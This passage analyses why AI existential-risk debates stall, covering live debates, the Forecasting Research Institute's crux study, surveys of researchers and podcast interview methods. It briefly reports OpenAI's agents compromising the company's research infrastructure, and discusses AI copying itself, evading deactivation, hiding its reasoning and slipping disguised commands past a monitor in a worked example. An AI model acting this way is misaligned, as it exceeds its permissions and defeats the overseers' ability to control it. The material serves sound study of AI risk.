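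LeCun told Griffiths that if people can't build advanced AI safely, "we're just not going to build it". He was predicting what would happen after people responded to the danger, while Tegmark was warning about what would happen if they didn't respond enough. Byrnes listed this problem first, and a better debate motion wouldn't have solved it.

Suppose superhuman AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took special care, and there is a 90% chance that people will take enough care to prevent one. The overall risk is then 5%. Two debaters could agree on all of this and still give different numbers, because one means the 50% risk without special care and the other means the 5% overall risk.

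Tegmark and LeCun did disagree, because Tegmark doubted that people would take enough care. He told Griffiths that a company that refuses to hand decisions to AI will lose to one that does, and that the same applies to armies and governments. LeCun's examples of restraint were nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers considered in the 1950s and gave up as too dangerous. But no company was losing customers to a rival that sold nuclear cars, so these examples are weak evidence of what people do when stopping means falling behind. A debate on that question could have used many historical cases.

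The same problem came up in June 2026 at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, where Liron Shapira debated a series of challengers from the audience. Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast on whether AI will cause human extinction. In the transcript Shapira published, a man called Federico argues that warnings like Shapira's will push researchers towards safety and so slow AI down. Shapira answers that humanity is generally insane and that Federico is assuming people are sane when he needs to prove it. But Shapira is also making an assumption about people. Forecasts of this kind are difficult because people's response depends partly on how many of them believe the forecast.

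### Who has to prove what

Mitchell wanted scientific evidence that AI threatens humanity, while Tegmark, in his rebuttal, wanted evidence that it doesn't and a plan for keeping superhuman AI aligned. Neither side had what the other wanted, so each could claim to be winning. Two months later, Hotz similarly asked Yudkowsky for extraordinary evidence.

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought that people who rule out dangerous AI any time soon should be sure enough to bet their lives on it. Another objected that hardly anyone would bet their life against other extreme possibilities, so the same test could justify very strange policies. The first answered that even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone who tells the public not to worry should be very sure. That calculation is a reason to spend some money on precautions, but it isn't evidence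 that extinction is more likely, and it leaves out the people who might die because restrictions delayed a medical advance. A third commenter thought people would believe in a meteor because several space agencies would publish separate calculations, but AI has no similar group of independent, trusted forecasters.

*Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates*, which draws on its author's PhD research, suggests that part of the difference comes from people's professions. Philosophers are often willing to act on a chain of reasoning, while engineers and working scientists tend to want an experiment or a proven theorem. If so, a debater can make many good arguments without persuading someone who wants experimental evidence.

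### One link or several routes

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker treats the case for worry as a series of assumptions that must all hold. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains that its supporters keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". If so, an opponent needs to refute only one of them. But Tegmark had described three routes to disaster, and ruling out one leaves the other two.

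Tegmark's routes all depend on somebody building superhuman AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody does, and each of the three routes then has an independent 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. The total risk is about 24%. An opponent who disproves one route reduces the total to 18%, while one who instead shows that the chance of superhuman AI is only 5% reduces it to about 2%.

LeCun mostly attacked the routes. He said that good AIs would defeat criminals' AIs, and that engineers would build machines with no wish to dominate anyone. Mitchell attacked the shared link, which would have been far more damaging if she could have shown that superhuman AI was a long way off. But LeCun thought human-level AI might come in 5 to 20 years, so he was closer to Bengio on timing than to Mitchell, his debate partner. Von Wendt speculates that this helped LeCun by making him seem moderate beside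 her.

### Trust and tolerance for risk

The economist Joshua Gans writes in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that he opposed the motion both before and after the debate. He found all four speakers too superficial to convince anyone. LeCun, who was on his side, made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to sort out the problems. LeCun's main argument was that engineers would make AI safe, so it was bound to work much better on people who already trusted engineers.

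Deferring to experts doesn't help much, since Bengio and LeCun disagree about AI risk despite having won the same prize for related work. *Some “meta-cruxes”* lists both deference and tolerance for risk among the differences behind such debates. Two people can agree that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to continue developing AI, because one is less willing to take the risk. In a live debate, this can easily look like a disagreement about AI.

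### Thinking in real time

Gans also had three arguments against the motion, none of which was used on stage. The best is that an AI smart enough to upgrade itself will face its own alignment problem, because the upgraded version might not share its goals. It might therefore stop upgrading itself, or go slowly while it looks for a solution, which would give people more time. Mitchell and LeCun could have used this argument, which Gans had made in a 2018 paper, but a debater with six minutes for an opening statement has to leave most things out.

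Shapira estimated this limit more directly after debating Robin Hanson for two hours in 2024. By Shapira's account, his own estimate of the chance of doom was about 50% and Hanson's was below 1%. To prepare, Shapira had read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI risk and had practised stating Hanson's position as Hanson would. Afterwards, he spent five hours reviewing the recording and judged that his arguments had been about 60% as good as he could have managed if he had been able to stop time to think.

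One argument Shapira missed was about how innovations spread. Hanson had said that growth depends on both inventing things and spreading them, and that spreading usually matters more. Afterwards, Shapira realised that one part of a giant AI could pass an idea to another part in under a millisecond. If spreading ideas holds back growth, Hanson's own theory implies that such an AI could grow extremely fast.

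It's a clever reply, but Hanson wasn't there to answer it. He could have said that spreading an invention also means building factories and persuading customers, which takes much longer than a millisecond. Shapira was comparing arguments that had faced an opponent with ones that hadn't, so the missing 40% may be worth less than he thought.

The debate did uncover some cruxes. Hanson tracks the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and thought it "not at all crazy" that people would still be better at some jobs in 2100. Shapira tracks how many kinds of problem AI can solve and how well. Hanson said that before tracking anything else he would want a theory of why it mattered and a reason to believe the theory. They also disagreed about whether human progress came mainly from better brains or from culture, meaning the ideas that people copy from each other and accumulate.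 Viewers complained that it felt more like an interview than a debate. Shapira spent most of the time asking Hanson questions, which may be why the debate uncovered these cruxes.

At Shapira's LessOnline event, each of his claims got 15 minutes, and a challenger had to leave as soon as half the audience raised flags. The first claim was that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon. One challenger didn't expect it before 2032, but Shapira considered that soon. He later said that 2050 would still be pretty soon, which left little to debate.

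A challenger, Ishan, did better on the second claim, that people won't align the first superintelligences. He argued that an untrained network has no goals, so there is no reason to expect training to leave a hidden goal of killing people beneath the trained behaviour. Shapira answered that the world tends towards superintelligent replicators, as it once tended towards life. When Ishan asked for evidence, Shapira began explaining what evidence anyone could have had before life existed. The flags went up soon after they reached this question, the same one on which Mitchell and Tegmark were stuck.

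### A debate with almost no argument about AI

In spring 2026, Shapira moderated a debate between Yudkowsky and an anonymous man who said he ran an AI laboratory and had paid $10,000 for the event. The man began by forfeiting, then spent most of the next 50 minutes on whether Yudkowsky's warnings might lead someone to attack AI researchers. Yudkowsky condemned such violence several times, but the man still held him responsible for any that might happen.

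The debate covered very little else. The opponent corrected Yudkowsky for describing language models as nothing but matrix multiplication, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. He also said that nobody can predict the future well enough to be so confident, and Yudkowsky answered with the lottery analogy he had used with Patel in 2023. The opponent raised technical objections too, but told viewers to ask their own AI assistants to explain them. Yudkowsky had come to discuss whether AI will kill everyone, but his opponent wanted to discuss him, so a clearer motion wouldn't have helped.

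### Whether to hold them at all

The AI safety company Conjecture has a standing offer to debate AI risk in public, preferably on a live stream. It argues that debates filter out weak arguments and force people either to stay consistent or to change their views when new evidence appears. A critic replied that many things sound good in a debate but fail under careful analysis, and that speakers who need to look good in public are under pressure to say them.

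The argument about consistency has some support, because LeCun's five-year bet is on record and anyone can hold him to it in 2028. The claim about filtering has less support, since Mitchell's argument about common sense was unchanged after two debates. Conjecture also gives priority to opponents with large audiences, who have the most to lose by conceding a point. It had earlier arranged more technical discussions between specialists, including Christiano's typed exchange with Alfour.

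On 20 September 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander thought Pinker, who had been dismissing fears of AI on social media, should defend his position against someone who would push back. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, another Munk Debate, where his opponent Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate.

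Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one anyway because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and wanted to read it back to him on stage. So he and Pinker hardly disagreed about what debates are good for. Alexander wanted to hold Pinker to account, which is close to Conjecture's argument about consistency.

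### Whether writing did better

Alexander did much of this in a letter, where he set out Pinker's old forecasts with their dates. In 2022, Pinker had doubted that larger models would fix failures such as not knowing how many trophies are on a table after you put down two and add one. GPT-4 could answer that question the following year. In 2023, Pinker had doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", but METR has since found that AI's time horizons do grow exponentially. On a stage, Pinker could have disputed the wording of each forecast, and few listeners could have checked.

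Writing also let Alexander answer Pinker's arguments in order. Pinker first argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can increase without limit. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that his argument relies on nothing more complicated than this. He cited a recent proof by an OpenAI model that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

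That is a good reply to somebody who keeps expecting AI to stop improving, but it doesn't address the point about experiments, because a mathematician doesn't need a laboratory. If designing a new weapon takes years of physical tests, an AI that is brilliant at mathematics may still have to wait for the results. Their disagreement probably depends more on how much a superintelligence could work out without experiments than on whether GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6. Yudkowsky and Hotz had touched on this when they argued about AlphaFold.

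*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026), Pinker's long reply of 23 November, begins with a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker then says that Alexander hasn't given dates for extinction, but that the scenario's writers considered 2027 the most likely year, which is only six weeks away. But in the scenario, companies automate AI research in 2027, and the passage he quoted puts the killing three years later. Alexander could have corrected this in one sentence in a live conversation, as Kokotajlo did when Patel misstated his forecast.

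Pinker had a similar problem in a 2022 written exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, where he objected to the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* thought this showed he hadn't understood the other side, who expect an AI to seek control because control is useful for almost any goal. LeCun made the same mistake aloud when he told Griffiths that machines would be like orangutans, which have no desire to dominate anyone. Writing gave Pinker time to think, but nobody interrupted him to say he was answering the wrong argument.

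The writer Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, thinks Alexander and Pinker are closer than they sound. Writing as the novelist Ayn Rand, she observes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it, and that they disagree only about what kind of machine it is. If she is right, their letters made more progress in two months than the Munk debaters did in one evening. But she also reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25% to 30%, while Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points". Someone who believes Alexander's figure would want much stricter regulation than someone who finds the scenarios preposterous, so the two may agree less about regulation than Robbins suggests.

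Four days after his long reply, Pinker made his case on the podcast of Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, in an episode titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). This was consistent with Pinker's earlier objection, which was to a contest in front of an audience and not to speaking. But a host who chose that title was less likely than Alexander to ask about the trophies.

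## Votes, surveys and structured studies of disagreement

Pinker's complaint that a debate depends on who happens to be in the audience applies to the Munk debate on AI. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI is an existential threat, 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* and a comment below it report that LeCun and Mitchell won because support for the motion fell, to 61% in the first reported result and 64% in the figure later given on the debate's website.

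A three-point change could easily come from who answered the email. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but 50% of the motion's supporters replied and 57% of its opponents did. The result would still be 64% to 36%. Even a perfect count would give only the net change. If 20% of the audience had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, the totals would be the same as if only 3% had switched from yes to no. The vote also can't show which arguments changed people's minds, and people who choose to attend a debate about AI risk aren't typical of the public.

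### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023, a group at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, spent much more time on the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events over the next year or two, and the other two were experts.

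The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out.

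This is discouraging for anyone who thinks better debates would settle the matter. The Munk debaters talked past each other, but these participants mostly didn't. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did, yet their estimates still differed by more than a factor of a hundred. One concerned participant, whom the report calls Yael, summarised the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go wrong, and the concerned case as the view that non-extinction looks conjunctive too.

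### How much a crux is worth

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. From these numbers, Rosenberg and colleagues could calculate how much each answer would matter.

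In their example, a forecaster called Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, she has to lower it to 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current 20% (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20).

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain somebody is about a yes-or-no question. For a probability p, it is

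H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 for someone at 50%. Alice's is 0.722 now. It will rise to 0.855 if the answer is yes, because a yes would move her to 28%, which is closer to 50%, and fall to 0.627 if the answer is no. She gives yes a 35% chance and no a 65% chance, so her expected entropy after the answer is 0.707. On average, the question removes 0.015, or about 2% of her uncertainty.

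That question is about as good as the ones that the concerned group found most informative. The best question for the median member of that group was whether alignment researchers would become less worried, and it removed 2.4% of the uncertainty. The sceptics' best was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and it removed 1.15%. Both questions were about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the median sceptic, the opinions of alignment researchers removed none of the uncertainty.

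A similar calculation shows whether learning the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer together. The best question by this measure was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The table shows how the answer would change the disagreement between Yael and Blake, a sceptic.

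| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if they reach it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into a 22% chance, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point smaller than the current gap. On the logarithmic scale they prefer, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement, and it was the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks. In CFAR's example about school uniforms, by contrast, settling the double crux changes somebody's mind completely.

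Even a reduction of a twentieth depends on averaging the two people's probabilities. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Blake hardly moves and Yael's two possible estimates average out to the current one. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thinks the conclusion is less likely, and so thinks Yael will probably be reassured when nothing happens. Blake and Yael therefore mostly disagree about whether such an AI will appear by 2030, and finding out would do little to settle how dangerous it would be.

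Sceptics with very low estimates can't expect their estimates to change much. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, since otherwise their estimate should already be higher.

### What has happened since

The table compares the median forecasts on some of the 2030 questions with the position in December 2026.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | December 2026 |
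|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| A developer tries to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Arguably yes |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | Open |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | Open, but looks unlikely |
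| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | Open, with no such federal rule yet |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | Open, but would need about 5% a year from now on |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 3% | Open |

This early check is biased towards yes, because an event can happen before the deadline but can hardly be ruled out before then, so it would be unfair to score the two groups on it. The mathematics question is still interesting because the sceptics thought success was more likely than the concerned group did. Recent AI proofs, such as the one by an OpenAI model that Alexander cited to Pinker, should count as success on almost any reading of the question. Neither group expected the answer to make much difference to the risk.

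The question about disabling an AI is harder to judge. The report's list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking that nobody asked for. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure, and OpenAI cut off access to one model and paused training. A strict judge might say that a temporary pause doesn't count as disabling a system. The median sceptic gave a yes only a 5% chance, but expected their estimate of catastrophe to be just 0.20% after a yes, compared with 0.12% after a no. Real evidence of AI misbehaving can therefore surprise sceptics like these and still leave their estimates far from the concerned group's.

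Podcasts help with the question about five alignment researchers: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Christiano sounded more worried in his 2026 interview than in 2023, and Soares has co-written a book predicting that everyone will die. Unless Christiano or Soares changes course, Nanda, Ngo and Shah would all have to halve their estimates.

Superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, from which it recruited the sceptics, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but it happened in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later review found that superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI did achieve. These errors are a reason to trust the sceptics less about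 when powerful AI will arrive, but we can infer little from them about whether such an AI would want to harm anyone.

### A thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about the next thousand years and about a wider range of bad outcomes, including AI causing extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and AI making people's lives very bad. The table gives the median answers, which needn't add up.

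| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned participants and the sceptics almost agreed when considering the next thousand years. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which introduces a podcast interview with Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, focuses mainly on the sceptics' long-run worry.

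Hotz had likewise said the danger was perhaps a thousand years away. Yudkowsky told him that timing didn't matter to the argument, but timing was one of the largest differences between the groups in this study.

Timing doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.02%. Some sceptics argued that few of the many goals an AI could have require killing everyone. Wolfram made much the same point with his mollusc shells. The sceptics also stressed how hard it is to kill everyone, including people in remote places, a point that got less attention on the podcasts. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the estimates were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, so only part of the gap comes from doubts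 about killing the last survivors.

The study gives less support to Christiano's idea of using economic growth as a test. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. In both groups, some saw fast growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control it.

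The clearest agreement with the podcasts is about evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. Amodei had told Patel much the same, although he was far more worried than the sceptics.

The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how common each view is. The organisers' funder, Open Philanthropy, also recommended many of the concerned participants. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions, so bad wording may have made some good cruxes look worthless.

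### Interviews and surveys of AI researchers

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences. Three quarters said during their interviews that they expected AGI eventually. Of those, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years and 40% mentioned a date between 50 and 200 years away.

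Gates asked researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Opinion was fairly evenly split. Some thought that normal research would solve the problem or that testing would catch it. Others said that people have alignment problems too. The researchers were also split on whether such systems would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and the sceptics often replied that engineers wouldn't design them that way. LeCun said much the same in the Munk Debate the following year, so his optimism wasn't unusual among researchers.

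An interview can also show how settled an opinion is. Thirty researchers said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date for it in the same interview. A questionnaire would have recorded only one answer. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is more encouraging than the Forecasting Research Institute's result, but a lasting effect may be small, and many of these researchers were new to the subject (only 41% had heard of AI alignment).

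Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into a survey of nine statements. He got answers from 111 people, about 10% of those he emailed. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. The answers fell into two clusters, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI.

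The results depend a lot on wording. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. A person can believe both, so neither figure shows how many AI experts are worried.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew technical terms. For instrumental convergence, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it.

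The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. About ten safety researchers in the sample, mostly from one fellowship, were both well-informed and worried, and they may explain much of the correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms.

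Field tried to test the effect of reading by randomly assigning each person one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. He found no clear difference in how their opinions changed, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's project offers a better test. Its 11 sceptics read a long series of essays on AI risk, questioned experts and could state the other side's arguments, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore doesn't explain their scepticism, though it may explain why many busy researchers aren't worried.

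A smaller interview study, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), asked 17 safety experts what their field is trying to achieve, to capture ideas too vague for a survey. It can reveal disagreements among people who already take the risk seriously, but it can't explain why other researchers don't.

### Every argument on one podcast

In the newest of these studies, *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed what guests said about AI risk in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, up to March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these by type. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for the basic disagreements that led to the others.

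The comparison on existential risk was between 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The table shows what guests talked about and what they disagreed about. Definitions make up the rest.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

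Guests talked most about current facts but disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. For instance, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether good AIs could repair the damage if something went wrong. Across all the interviews, guests divided mainly over whether AI is something its makers design or something that emerges with abilities they didn't foresee. This is similar to Field's division between tools and agents, which he based on questionnaires.

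Koçak and colleagues point out that the Forecasting Research Institute also traced the disagreement to differences over causes and forecasts more than over morals. But the institute also found that people differ in how much they trust arguments with many steps, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the five types. A guest who distrusts such arguments might accept each premise and still reject the conclusion.

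The method also relies on the models to fill in what speakers leave out. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated, and guests left values unstated more often than any other type of premise. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. That check doesn't cover the later step, in which the models decide which disagreements are basic.

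A bigger limitation is that a disagreement isn't necessarily a crux. A transcript can show that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how gradually AI will improve, but it won't show whether LeCun would worry if he turned out to be wrong unless somebody asks him. The institute did ask its participants this kind of question, and they often said no. One of the two groups' widest disagreements about the near future was whether the US would require tests before AI systems are deployed, which they gave probabilities of 80% and 10%. Yet the median member of each group said that learning the answer wouldn't change their estimate of catastrophe at all.

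## How interviewers draw out a crux, and how far transcripts can be trusted

Patel, Filan and Wiblin have each explained what they try to do in an interview, and none of them is trying to win an argument. On AXRP, Filan talks to researchers about their papers to learn why they wrote them and how the work might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. On The Filan Cabinet, which he also hosts, he aims to clarify how the guest understands a topic. Wiblin calls his interviews collaborations. Patel says podcasting has trained him to invite a guest to make a point instead of making claims himself, so that he can push back or ask for clarification. But he spent much of the Yudkowsky interview defending his own claims, and he suggested the conclusion about small improvements to Douglas and Bricken, who then agreed with it.

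### Preparation

In *How I prep for interviews*, Patel (2026) says he spends about a week preparing for each guest. For a historian or scientist, he reads their books and papers and writes down questions as he goes. AI interviews are harder to prepare for because there is often no textbook, and outsiders didn't know what Sutskever's company was working on when Patel interviewed him. If a guest works on a common kind of algorithm, Patel may write the code for it himself, which helps him find gaps in his understanding. Days into preparing for Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, he realised he didn't know how a reward from outside a network could be used to work out which of the numbers inside it to adjust. Had he not noticed this, he would have had to use interview time on a point that Sutton considers basic.

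Wiblin and his producer, Keiran Harris, described their methods in a 2022 episode from 80,000 Hours. They often prepare five to ten pages of questions that they never use, and they look for questions the guest hasn't answered elsewhere. If the guest has already given a good talk on the basics, they may put it at the start of the episode so the interview can skip them. They also record for three hours or more. Harris reasons that a guest with a standard 60-minute routine has to say something new in the third hour.

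*Some reasons why Rob thinks long … interviews are an unusually good medium*, a listener's notes on Wiblin's case for long interviews, adds that guests nearly always have to cover the basics, so short interviews rarely reach the replies to objections. If the basics take 40 minutes, three one-hour interviews leave one hour in total for everything else, while one three-hour interview leaves two hours and 20 minutes. But Wolfram's four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky showed that length doesn't make up for a lack of preparation.

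### Getting past the prepared answer

Patel began his 2023 interview with Christiano by asking for a concrete picture of a good world after AGI. He had asked three earlier guests the same question and hadn't been satisfied with their answers. Christiano warned that it's hard to be concrete about the distant future without saying silly things, then described people putting their money in an index fund while AIs run the companies and fight the wars on their behalf. A more abstract answer, such as one about human flourishing, probably wouldn't have mentioned AIs fighting wars.

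Patel then said that Shulman expected something like a thousand years of intellectual progress in a month, and asked whether people would really want to keep superhuman AIs enslaved forever. Christiano replied that his view was perhaps less extreme than Shulman's. Naming someone with a different view helps listeners because they can look up what that person said. It helps less if the host misstates the view, since that person usually isn't there to object.

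Asking for a number makes guests' views easier to compare, because "quite likely" could mean 30% or 80%. In 2026, Patel got Christiano to put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. The host can then ask what would change the number, and check the answers against each other by the same averaging that the Forecasting Research Institute used. A guest who gives a 30% chance of an AI takeover, rising to 60% if models learn to hide their reasoning and falling to 10% if they don't, must think there is a 40% chance that models will learn to do this. If the guest calls that very unlikely, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and the host can ask which one the guest would change.

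A host can also restate the guest's position and let the guest correct it. After Kokotajlo corrected Patel's summary of his forecast, for example, Patel could have tried again by saying that Kokotajlo expected people to lose control but perhaps survive. Each correction narrows down what the guest believes, as long as the other speaker accepts it. Hotz kept claiming that Yudkowsky had given up on foom even after Yudkowsky told him he hadn't.

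Patel also goes back to questions that a guest has avoided. About six minutes into the 2023 interview, he asked what would make Christiano willing to hand the future over to AIs, noting that Christiano was a member of the Anthropic trust that would eventually choose most of the company's board. Christiano answered that neither he nor Anthropic should make that decision, and admitted that this wasn't a full answer. Patel got a better one by telling him he didn't have to speak for Anthropic, saying he wasn't asking about the process, and repeating the question. Christiano then said he probably wouldn't be happy to replace people with machines even in a hundred years, because people would need longer to work out what they wanted.

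Wiblin objects once, lets the guest reply and moves on, because he found that when he argues against a guest's claim, the guest very often just repeats it. This doesn't conflict with Patel's persistence, since Patel was repeating a question that Christiano hadn't answered, not an objection. Wiblin admits that listeners may take his silence for agreement. His rule also makes double cruxes harder to find, because finding one requires both people to say what they think.

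Harris's main complaint is that Wiblin asks two questions at once, such as what a study found and what the guest wants to work on next. This produces long answers and lets a guest skip the harder question unnoticed. Adams apologised to Bankless listeners for the same habit, saying he had sometimes asked Yudkowsky several questions at once when he could take in only one.

### One disagreement at a time

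After watching Hotz debate Yudkowsky, Miessler complained that debaters repeat their positions without settling anything. He proposed that they find one disagreement, state their positions on it, listen to the rebuttal and decide whether they have resolved it. They would then either repeat these steps or move on to the next disagreement.

Suppose Ana and Ben run an AI company, and Ben wants to release a new agent now while Ana wants to wait.

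1. They pick one disagreement, which is whether staff would notice if the agent tried to copy itself onto outside computers. Both say that their view of the release depends on the answer.
2. Ben thinks they would notice, because a monitoring program reads every command the agent runs.
3. Ana replies that in last month's test the monitor missed 15% of forbidden commands.
4. They check whether this settles it. Ben says it doesn't, because the agent would need three such commands to copy itself. If the monitor misses each one 15% of the time, it misses all three only about once in 300 attempts. Ana answers that the misses aren't independent, since a disguise that works once will probably work again.
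5. They go round again, this time on whether the misses are independent. They agree to run 100 three-command attempts. If ten or more get through unnoticed, Ben will support waiting. If two or fewer do, Ana will support the release.

Ana and Ben started with a disagreement about a release and ended with one about a statistic they can measure. They also did two things that Miessler's procedure doesn't ask for. Before arguing about the disagreement, they checked that it mattered to both of them. Otherwise they might have spent an hour on something that wasn't a crux. They also said in advance what result would change their minds, without which they might have kept arguing without settling anything.

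Miessler's own example also stops too early, at the rebuttal. He pairs the claim that people will have time to adjust with the reply that they won't, citing evolution and GPT-4, but somebody still has to ask Hotz whether he accepts that reply. Miessler would like people to collect such pairs in a shared online repository, which could save later debaters much repetition, particularly if each entry also recorded where the two sides got stuck.

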